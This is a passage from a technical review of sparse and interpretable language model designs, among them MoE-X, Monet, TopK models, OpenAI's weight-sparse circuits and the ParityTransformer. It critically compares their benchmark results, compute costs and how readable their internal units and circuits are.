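| MoE-X, small | 180M | 19.42 |
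| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 17.19 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, medium | 555M | 15.43 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555M | 14.78 |

MoE-X used 45 to 57 per cent more parameters per token than GPT-2 and stored several times as many in total. With those extra parameters, any mixture of experts should beat a dense model, and the ordinary one did. The ordinary mixture of experts is the right baseline for measuring how much capability is lost to readability, since it differs from MoE-X only in its router and the sparsity inside its experts. Against that baseline, MoE-X was 0.06 nats worse at the small size and 0.04 nats better at the medium one. It had the lower perplexity in three of eight comparisons, which covered four test sets at both sizes. These results suggest that making the experts sparse reduces capability only a little when the model already has routing.

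Automated descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X model were about as accurate as those for the SAE on GPT-2 Small. Descriptions for the medium MoE-X model were more accurate than the SAE's, but that model is also larger than GPT-2 Small, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from MoE-X's design.

### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Eight experts are far too few to give every concept its own expert. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, wanted hundreds of thousands, which would normally take too much memory. By their estimate, an earlier design with a million one-neuron experts would need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer. Monet builds its experts from interchangeable halves. In the simpler version, a layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and expert (i, j) joins input half i to output half j:

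Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here U and V are weight matrices, b and c are constants and σ is the activation function. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, while the parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. A second version, called vertical decomposition, splits each expert into left and right halves.

Park and colleagues trained both versions and ordinary models of the LLaMA design on 100 billion tokens each. They compared average accuracy on eight benchmarks, without giving the models worked examples:

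| Ordinary model | Monet | Ordinary score | Monet, simpler version | Monet, vertical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M | 850M | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.511 |

This is a stricter baseline than the one for MoE-X on text, because the models have nearly the same total number of parameters. Monet scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower than the ordinary models. For comparison, tripling the size of the ordinary model, from 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters, gained only 3.6 points. Interpolating between the ordinary models suggests that the largest vertical Monet performed like an ordinary model of about 2.9 billion parameters, or 2.6 billion when the models saw five worked examples first. It therefore needed roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many parameters for the same score, though benchmark averages are noisy and the comparison doesn't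 measure speed.

The paper contrasts these results with SAEs spliced into Google's Gemma 2 2B. That model's average score fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with SAEs on the MLP outputs, and to 0.337 with SAEs on the residual stream. Random guessing would score about 0.32 on this set, so the residual-stream SAEs removed almost all the ability the benchmarks measure.

It is less clear that Monet's experts are monosemantic. One expert, which the paper labels "Chemical Compounds", fires on SO₂ and CCl₄, but also on "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" in passages that seem to be about the nutritional value of mixtures, so it may detect the notation of formulas more than chemistry. In their chess tests, Yang and colleagues found that both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary transformer. They suspected that experts built from shared halves can't specialise independently. They were promoting a rival design,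 and they scored neurons while Monet's claim concerns whole experts, but theirs is the only direct comparison of the two designs.

### Sparsity as a training aid

Another approach imposes sparsity only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories. Extra gates rated the relevance of neurons and attention units for each input. The model processed the text normally and, in parallel, with only the k most relevant units switched on, where k ranged from 1 to 8. Training minimised the sum of the two losses. Afterwards the team discarded the gates, which left a standard transformer that runs at normal speed.

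The models became easier to analyse by most of the reported measures. On the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, an automated search found circuits of 30 to 70 connections, against 79 in the ordinary model. In the one version whose neurons were scored, the accuracy of automated neuron descriptions, measured as a correlation, rose from 0.41 to 0.46. SAEs trained on the models needed 4.0 to 5.5 active latents per token instead of 7.2.

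The abstract reports these gains "without compromising language modelling performance", but perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13 to 22 per cent (0.12 to 0.20 nats of loss). The models were not compared at equal loss, so part of the reduction in circuit size may only reflect what the higher-perplexity models failed to learn.

In the version that chose units for the whole network at once, perplexity surprisingly improved as the constraint tightened, falling steadily from 6.97 with k = 8 to 6.49 with k = 1. If the model did worse because it had too little room for features, perplexity should have risen. Training a small model on two objectives at once may account for more of the lost performance than sparsity does, though with one figure per setting the trend could be noise.

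Ferrao and colleagues also concluded that their models were less sparse overall, because the L1 norm rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, so a network with a few strong units can have a higher norm than one with many weak units. The increase therefore doesn't show that more units were active. The paper also describes the measure as a norm of activations in one place and of weights in another, which makes it harder to interpret.

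### TopK language models

The designs so far leave the residual stream dense. Takahashi and colleagues made it sparse, which is a much harsher constraint because all the layers pass information through it. In most layers of a Llama-style transformer, they applied the TopK rule from SAEs to the hidden state, keeping 64 entries, or about 3 per cent at a width of 2,048. The hidden state in these layers then has the same form as a TopK SAE's latents, without a separate SAE.

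Two adjustments made training work better. The last two layers stay dense, and the sparsity arrives gradually. With f as an ordinary activation function, a sparse layer outputs

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

where α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20 per cent of training. Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that standard training recipes suit dense models, so the network should start as one. They trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers and widths of 1,024 and 2,048 on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, along with ordinary models of the same depth and width.

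The sparse units do seem more selective. Token entropy, which measures how widely a neuron's activation spreads over the vocabulary, was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and mostly 8 to 9.5 in the ordinary model. In natural logarithms, the lower range corresponds to an even spread over several hundred tokens and the higher range to one over several thousand or more. The sparse models also scored better on a second measure, based on whether the tokens had similar meanings. Both comparisons are with dense models, so they don't establish that the units are as readable as an SAE's latents.

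Because a hidden dimension keeps its position throughout the network, the team could follow one unit across layers and during training. Dimension 894 responded to the word "work", only in the lower layers for the first thousand training steps and later in almost all layers. Raising its activation made the model write about power plants and engines. Steering another unit, for numbers, produced text such as "seventeen: from the five: Three from the five five". The units therefore have causal effects, but strong steering can make the output incoherent.

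### What the TopK benchmarks show

The largest models give the clearest view of the cost. The last column shows what random guessing would score:

| 24 layers, width 2,048 | Ordinary | Sparse | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 11.73 | 21.98 | |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 38.8% | 35.1% | about 0% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.1% | 32.6% | 25% |
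| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5% | 21.4% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |

Takahashi and colleagues' sparse model lost 31 points of accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and kept only about a fifth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. On HellaSwag it kept less than a quarter. These results don't support their description of the differences in accuracy as "just a few points" or their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance".

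The two models score alike mostly on tests that neither can do. The ordinary model scored barely above chance on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, so a model that had learned nothing would have come within a few points of it on both. The sparse model's higher score on OpenBookQA is therefore not evidence of an advantage. LAMBADA is the exception, because guessing the last word of a passage almost never succeeds and the sparse model still scored close to the ordinary one.

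The loss rose by 0.22 nats, so the 24-layer sparse model predicted text like its training data less well than the ordinary 8-layer model of the same width. That 8-layer model had a perplexity of 11.22 and scored 58.1 per cent on ARC-Easy. Even the smallest ordinary model, with 8 layers and a width of 1,024, scored 50.0 per cent despite a perplexity of 14.67. The sparse model's benchmark scores are thus much worse than its perplexity would suggest. Its perplexity on WikiText also nearly doubled, so it may have performed badly on text unlike its training data.

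In terms of compute, the losses are 2.45 and 2.23 nats, a ratio of about 1.10. The power law with an illustrative exponent of 0.06 turns this into

(2.454 / 2.233)^(1/0.06) ≈ 4.8

so the sparse model would need about five times the training compute to catch up. This is only a rough estimate. Nobody has fitted the exponent to these models, and subtracting an irreducible loss would raise the figure by an unknown amount. It also assumes that sparse models improve with compute as fast as ordinary ones. But the 8-layer model provides a check that doesn't depend on the formula. It did better with a third of the layers and the same amount of text, which suggests a multiplier of about three or more.

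The assumption of equal improvement looks doubtful. At a width of 2,048, the sparse model's extra loss rose from 0.09 nats with 8 layers to 0.17 with 16 and 0.22 with 24. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.18 nats but the sparse model's by only 0.06. The gap may grow partly because the two dense layers at the end make up a quarter of the 8-layer model but only a twelfth of the 24-layer one. Without those layers, an 8-layer model of width 1,024 had a perplexity of 19.40 instead of 16.13.

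The paper argues for a good trade-off partly by comparing sparse models with a narrower ordinary model. With 8 layers, a sparse model of width 2,048 reached a perplexity of 12.32, compared with 14.67 for an ordinary model of width 1,024. Widening the sparse model to 4,096 lowered its perplexity to 10.16, but widening it to 8,192 gave no further improvement. Extra width can therefore make up for the constraint, as the capacity theory predicts. But doubling the width at least doubles the number of parameters, and an ordinary model of width 2,048 did better than the sparse model of the same width, reaching 11.22.

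Takahashi and colleagues also varied the number of active entries in the 8-layer model of width 1,024. Several rows of benchmark accuracies in these experiments are identical for different settings, which looks like a copying error, so the perplexities are safer to use:

| Entries kept, out of 1,024 | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 15.81 | 0.07 |
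| Ordinary model | 14.67 | 0 |

Keeping half of all the entries instead of 64 removed only about a fifth of the extra loss, so most of the extra loss in this model didn't come from allowing too few active units. One possible cause is that TopK keeps the largest values rather than the largest absolute values, so it discards strongly negative entries that an ordinary residual stream can use. It also interrupts the path that carries information and training signals through a deep network unchanged. A design that kept that path intact might be just as sparse and have much less extra loss.

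## November 2025: models with almost all weights set to zero

The TopK language models interrupted the residual stream, which may have caused much of their extra loss. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI left the stream dense and removed connections instead, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. They found circuits simple enough to explain connection by connection. They also reported that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with comparable capability, the largest increase of any design so far.

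### Training with few connections

Most of the models are GPT-2-style transformers with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. In each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If the updated weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and two are kept, the result is 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next update also covers every weight. But it is set back to zero unless that single update makes it one of the largest in its matrix, so a connection that would become useful only gradually may never form.

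Training starts with dense weight matrices. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. In the most extreme case, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. Wherever a layer reads, transforms or writes information, it also keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. This preserves strongly negative values, unlike the rule in the TopK language models.

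The design includes one dense shortcut, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens. The table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest models, but each entry is easy to interpret because it applies to only one pair.

The training text was about 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The models processed at most 256 tokens at a time. Their losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats are therefore not comparable with those of models trained on ordinary prose.

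### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuits for their 20 Python tasks. The tasks include closing a string, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, and closing a list with the right number of brackets. A circuit consists of nodes, each of which is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An automated search gives every node an on-off switch, and switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on, and selects the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The score is the geometric mean across tasks of the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

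The sparse model's circuits were 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with equal pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar for stricter and looser task losses. Part of this gap comes from measuring circuit size by counting connections. If ten nodes feed ten others in an ordinary model, the circuit has 100 connections, because almost no weight is exactly zero. A sparse model with the same 20 nodes might have only a dozen. A later replication counted nodes, which is a useful check.

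The circuit for closing a string is the clearest example of the benefit of sparsity. In the first layer's MLP, one neuron detects opening quotation marks and another records their type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, which is matched against a query to determine where the head attends. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string.

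The circuit's 12 nodes and 9 connections are nearly enough to do the task, and deleting a task's circuit from the full model badly damages performance on that task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, whereas a single MLP neuron in an ordinary model of width 2,048 has 4,096. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all kinds of training text, not only strings, the loss rose by only 0.000026 nats.

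A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages its value over all the preceding text. A later head closes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close one bracket too many, and a very long list should dilute the average until the model closes too few. Both mistakes occurred in the unpruned model, and the attack also worked on ordinary models of similar capability. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for an explanation than the circuit's small size.

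The nesting circuit was harder to isolate, though. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out another 59 channels and neurons, with 1,217 connections, and rescaled two activations to make up for parts they considered redundant. Explaining each of the three circuits by hand took about a day, and the researchers had picked those tasks because they looked simple. Average circuits in their scaling experiments had hundreds or thousands of connections. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the quote circuit came from an older model with 118 million parameters, trained by a slightly different method.

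### A replication, and a problem with pruning

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero, and measured circuit size by counting nodes. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage of sparse models therefore doesn't come entirely from counting connections, though it may vary a lot between tasks.

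Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the equivalent sentence about Mia with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. With so many nodes to choose from, the search can remove exactly those that prevent the model from giving the target answer.

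Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned a model only on sentences where the two people had different genders. The complete model was also 81 per cent accurate on sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of those wrong. They apparently used the rule "use the opposite gender to the second name", which works on the pruning examples but can't be how the original model worked.

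Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, and later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, but they acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test in which the unused nodes take values from other texts. Since they pruned both kinds of model the same way, the 16-fold ratio is more trustworthy than the absolute circuit sizes. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which unused nodes to switch off, so that a circuit couldn't rely on one convenient combination.

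In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights without pruning the model. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a rule for when that weight matters. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 35 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights passed on a new piece of text, but only 15 per cent passed reliably across ten. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter passed. These rates are far higher than in ordinary models, but most nonzero weights in a sparse model still have no short explanation.

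### The capability-interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. The best available combinations of the two form a frontier. Some changes to a model only exchange one for the other, while others improve the frontier itself:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
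|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |

A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. The larger model can therefore compute more functions, even though each neuron has fewer connections. This fits the theory of superposition, in which features overlap less when a model has enough room for them.

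Training on more text lowers the loss without constraining the model any further, but it usually makes the circuits larger. Some of the conflict between capability and small circuits therefore appears even when the design doesn't change. The extra training may add small corrections from many nodes, which would improve the model's predictions but enlarge its circuits.

The frontier also covers only models of modest size. Gao and colleagues describe scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while keeping the models interpretable, as an unsolved problem, and they kept that statement in the ICML 2026 version of the paper.

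### Where the hundredfold cost comes from

Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, called the training expense "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He also saw having to train a model to be interpretable in the first place as a downside, but accepted it because it made the circuits so clean. The estimated training expense is far above the 8 to 14 times that Mack and colleagues later gave for constraining activations instead. Gao and colleagues describe several causes in detail but don't say how much each contributes.

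Multiplying by zeros could account for most of the extra computation. The models store their matrices in full, so a model with 1 billion weights needs as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of that size, even if only 1 million weights are nonzero. If it predicts text only as well as an ordinary model with 1 million weights, it uses 1,000 times as much arithmetic per token as that model. If it matches an ordinary model with 10 million weights, the factor is 100. These two cases cover the whole published range, and neither assumes that a nonzero weight in a sparse model is less useful than a weight in an ordinary one.

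Skipping the zeros is difficult on current hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of their arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. The nonzero weights are scattered across each matrix, so almost every block contains mostly zeros. The GPU's other arithmetic units, CUDA cores, can handle scattered weights, but Nvidia's H100 performs about 60 trillion operations per second on them, against 989 trillion on its Tensor Cores. Based on these speeds alone, CUDA cores should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the true threshold was below 1 per cent. If the time then falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand still takes about a tenth as long as a dense one.

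Tensor Cores do support one sparse pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) notes that this pattern covers matrices that are 50 per cent sparse and can at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues doubt that even purpose-built chips could close the speed gap with dense models. A chip for scattered weights must send each one separately to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic.

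Training has a further obstacle, because sparse weights can speed up only two of the three multiplications it requires for each weight matrix. Those two compute the layer's output and pass the error signal back to earlier layers. The third computes the gradients of the weights by multiplying two dense matrices of activations and error signals, and the procedure needs the complete result because any weight now at zero might need to become nonzero. The three multiplications are about equal in size, so training would run at most three times as fast even if the first two took no time.

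*Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) describes a layer that stores only its nonzero connections and computes gradients only for those. With one weight in ten nonzero, a single layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights trained 3.7 times as fast as a dense layer and 8 times as fast as a dense layer with its zeros masked out, so masking was slower than using no sparsity. But these measurements used batches of a few inputs on a consumer graphics card. Training a large language model processes thousands of tokens together, which suits Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, much better. The layer also gets no gradient for missing connections, so choosing which ones to add requires another method.

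*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that dividing sparse work between the two kinds of core speeds up training at billion-parameter scale. Its sparsity comes from a mild penalty on activations rather than from zero weights, and the penalty had a negligible effect on performance.

Optimisation also accounts for some of the lost capability, though nobody has measured how much. Many neurons in the OpenAI models die during training, meaning they stop contributing anything, which wastes the computation used on them. Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this by guaranteeing each neuron at least four nonzero weights, but the rule made the loss worse. They also suspect that their method searches inefficiently for good sets of connections. The optimiser keeps running averages of the gradients for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding the less important averages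 to save memory made training worse.

Starting with a dense model also adds computation. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 1 to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25 per cent over the whole run. Even hardware that skipped every zero without overhead would then reduce the computation only about fourfold. Drori used an exponential decline instead, which lowers the average to about 8 per cent for his sparsest model and raises the possible reduction to about twelvefold. His loss also improved slightly. In his tests, his code trained about three times as fast as OpenAI's, so at least some of the original training time was due to the implementation.

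That leaves lost expressiveness, the possibility that a sparse network can't compute enough useful functions. Removing weights from a model of fixed size does raise its loss, as the frontier shows. But Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained language models on web text with sparsity from zero to 93.75 per cent, and found that at a fixed number of nonzero weights, the loss fell slightly as the total size grew, then levelled off or rose a little. They attribute the levelling-off to a lack of data for the larger models. At the best level of sparsity, their models needed 8 to 10 times fewer training operations to match dense ones, counting only operations on nonzero weights.

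If zero weights took no compute, moderately sparse models might therefore need less compute than ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues avoided computing full gradients by removing the smallest weights and adding new connections at random, which suggests that there are workable ways to search for connections without full gradients. But their sparsest models kept one weight in 16, not one in 1,000. They also didn't limit activations or test whether the models were easier to interpret. Sparsity strict enough to make circuits readable could still make each nonzero weight contribute less.

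In the theory of computation in superposition, a layer with a separate neuron for every feature can have fewer nonzero weights than a layer whose features share neurons, but its matrices are far larger. Hardware built for dense matrices does the arithmetic for the zeros too. An ordinary model avoids this extra computation by sharing neurons between features. The theory therefore leads to a similar conclusion, that the extra computation comes partly from separating the features.

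### What stays mixed

Even in the sparsest models, many nodes are not monosemantic. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though this happens much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues consider two explanations. A small amount of superposition within groups of a few nodes might help models of any size, or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer where sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents. If width is the problem, the overlap should shrink as models get wider at a fixed number of nonzero weights, but some should persist if a little superposition is useful in itself.

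Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One node in the nesting task has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one list, and inside a list within a list. To test how much these levels matter, the team restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured the task loss. The results were noisy, but at the same total size, models with more nonzero weights generally performed better under this restriction. These models also have larger circuits, so they count as harder to interpret by that measure. Removing weights can therefore make a circuit smaller but each of its nodes more complicated to describe, and the frontier only accounts for the circuit's size.

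### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

Building a leading model this way is impractically expensive, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

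A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. Setting the node for quote type as if a string had opened with a single quote made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a node that detects lines beginning with "while" had a weaker effect. The team tested only these two cases and described the results as preliminary.

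To get around the inefficiency, OpenAI suggested either extracting sparse circuits from dense models or training interpretable models more efficiently. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes the first approach, splitting an existing model's weight matrices into sparse factors without training a second model.

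## 2026: sparse bottlenecks made cheaper, and a law for width and sparsity

The weight-sparse models spent most of their computation multiplying by zeros, and the TopK language models may have lost capability because their sparse layers interrupted the residual stream. In 2026, two groups published designs that keep the residual stream dense and apply activation sparsity only at the MLPs. In July, Mack and colleagues introduced the ParityTransformer, which reduced the compute multiplier to roughly 8 to 14. In October, Korznikov and colleagues used a family of small models, the Sparse Transformers, to measure how much extra width makes up for few active neurons.

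### Computing a dictionary instead of storing it

The ParityTransformer has a bottleneck much like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before every MLP. An encoder selects a few features of the residual stream, a decoder adds up their directions, and the MLP receives only the sum. If these directions had to be learned, the encoders and decoders would add about 3.2 billion parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 24 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 entries and 32,768 features per layer.

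Loading the directions would also take time, because a GPU keeps large matrices in a separate memory and has to move them onto the chip before multiplying. A mixture-of-experts model can load an expert once and use it for many tokens, but a rare feature might be active on only one token in a batch, so the GPU would load its whole direction just for that token.

Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. The sign of each entry in the direction depends on a fixed subset of the bits. It is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. An entry that depends on the first and last bits is positive because they contain two ones, while an entry that depends on the first two bits is negative because they contain one. The model is named after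 parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. Every entry has magnitude 1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream.

The GPU then needs only a list of the bits each entry checks. At a width of 2,048, this list has 2,048 rows of 22 bits. It takes up less than 6 kilobytes and fits in the chip's fastest memory.

The directions should also interfere with each other as little as possible. If two directions differ in sign in D of their d entries, their cosine similarity is 1 − 2D/d, so they are perpendicular when exactly half the signs differ. Mack and colleagues chose the subsets of bits using an error-correcting code, a construction that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. They proved that the cosine similarity of any two different directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value, or about 0.045 at a width of 2,048. With 48 features active, these small overlaps typically add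 up to noise of about 15 per cent of one feature's strength.

Unlike an SAE's directions, these directions are arbitrary and fixed before training, so the rest of the model must learn to represent useful features along them. The design relies on the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will come to represent interpretable features if the model is trained through a sparse bottleneck.

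### Searching from parents to children

Even without a stored dictionary, scoring every feature on every token would be slow. The encoder therefore searches a hierarchy of features from the top down. The top-level features are the individual entries of the residual stream, so their scores need no calculation. Each feature has a fixed list of child features on the level below, and the encoder scores only the children of features it has already selected.

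In a small model with three levels, the encoder keeps the 16 strongest of 1,024 top-level features and scores 256 children of each. It keeps the 32 strongest of those 4,096 candidates. It then scores 256 children of each of the 32 and keeps 64. It calculates about 12,000 scores in total, although the dictionary has 131,072 features. Most of the models have only two levels, with 48 of 32,768 features active on each token.

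The children are quick to score because a child's number is its parent's number with certain bits flipped. Flipping the same bits always reverses the same signs, whatever the parent. The child's direction is therefore the parent's direction φ multiplied entry by entry by a fixed pattern of signs, γ. Its score on the activation x is

(φ ∗ γ) · x = γ · (φ ∗ x)

The encoder can multiply x by the parent's signs once and then compare the result with all the patterns. Because every parent uses the same patterns, the comparison is one multiplication by a shared dense matrix, which GPUs do efficiently.

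The search can miss useful features because a child can be active only if one of its parents is. The parent-child links are random, so the model has to learn to arrange its features around them. In early experiments, up to 90 per cent of features stopped being selected. Mack and colleagues fixed this by measuring each feature's score against its own running average and spread, so that features with typically low scores could still be selected.

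### What the bottleneck costs

The calculated dictionary saves a great deal of time compared with a stored one. The last two columns show the training time per token as a multiple of the ordinary model's:

| Model | Features per layer | Calculated dictionary | Stored dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205M, two levels | 32,768 | 1.47 | 4.62 |
| 205M, three levels | 131,072 | 2.06 | 16.4 |
| 1.3B, two levels | 32,768 | 1.22 | 3.15 |
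| 1.3B, three levels | 131,072 | 1.55 | Out of memory |

Most of the remaining overhead comes from the extra training text. The two-level models needed 6.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary model at the large size and 9.4 times as many at the small one, which gives the total multipliers of about 8 and 14. The three-level small model reached a slightly lower loss (3.133 versus 3.158) but took 2.06 times as long per token, so its multiplier is about 19.

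Even if the bottleneck took no time to compute, the large model would still need 6.7 times the compute. Slow hardware may be the main problem for weight-sparse models, but it is not the main problem here. The bottleneck may block information that the MLP needs, in which case some extra loss should remain however long training lasts. Alternatively, the model may be slow to learn to use the fixed directions, and the gap should eventually close.

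The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two ordinary models were trained on only 3.0 and 2.13 billion tokens, while the ParityTransformers were trained on 20 billion. Nobody knows how many tokens a ParityTransformer would need to match a fully trained ordinary model. With the illustrative exponent of 0.06, the large ordinary model would reach a loss of about 2.52 after 20 billion tokens, compared with the ParityTransformer's 2.81. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck "imposes no obvious ceiling in capabilities", but a ceiling below the ordinary model's eventual performance would not show up in their comparison. They put the cost of training the large ParityTransformer at about $640, so training an ordinary model on the same text would have cost around $500.

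The small model's multiplier may also be too low. Near the end of training, the loss normally drops quickly as the learning rate is lowered. A large ordinary model that Mack and colleagues stopped before this stage needed 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1 per cent of the ParityTransformer's loss. A run that completed its schedule needed only 3.0 billion, and they used that run to estimate the large model's multiplier. For the small model, however, they used a baseline that was stopped early. If completing the schedule would have reduced the tokens it needed by the same proportion, the small model's multiplier would be about 30 instead of 14.

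It is therefore hard to tell whether the loss of capability shrinks with scale. The small ParityTransformer was also trained on almost 100 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 15, so the small one had probably already gained most of what training on more text could give it.

### What the extra compute buys

Mack and colleagues ran the main interpretability tests on another version of the large model, whose training also rewarded accurate reconstruction and features that varied in strength from token to token. Its loss was 2.842 instead of 2.808, which would raise the compute multiplier from about 8 to about 10 under the same power law.

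They compared it with SAEs trained on the ordinary model of similar loss, using the SAEBench tests. On sparse probing, the built-in features scored 0.802, against 0.786 for a TopK SAE and 0.769 for a Matryoshka SAE, a design intended to keep general features intact as the dictionary grows. The built-in features also showed almost no absorption, in which a general latent stops firing because a more specific one has taken over. The hierarchy may help with this, since a child can't be active without a parent. Automated descriptions of the built-in features were less accurate than those for either SAE, at 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. The ordinary model with an SAE is therefore better if units are judged by how well a language model can describe them, and it also needs far less training.

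The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs in editing tests on three well-studied behaviours: choosing which person receives an object, choosing a pronoun to suit an occupation, and completing a year so that a war ends after it began. Its advantage was smallest on the first, which depends mostly on attention.

However, one edit in the ParityTransformer could replace an active feature with a different one, while one edit in an SAE changed the strength of a single latent, so the same replacement took two edits. A fairer comparison would be two edits in the ParityTransformer against four in an SAE. The test on years also had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run.

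Steering worked better in the ParityTransformer than with SAEs, but its effect was still weak. GPT-4o-mini rated how far steered text had moved towards each of 100 concepts, on a scale where 0.5 meant very subtle hints and 2 meant that the concept dominated. The best average was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the SAE. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the parts of the steering change that don't correspond to normal features.

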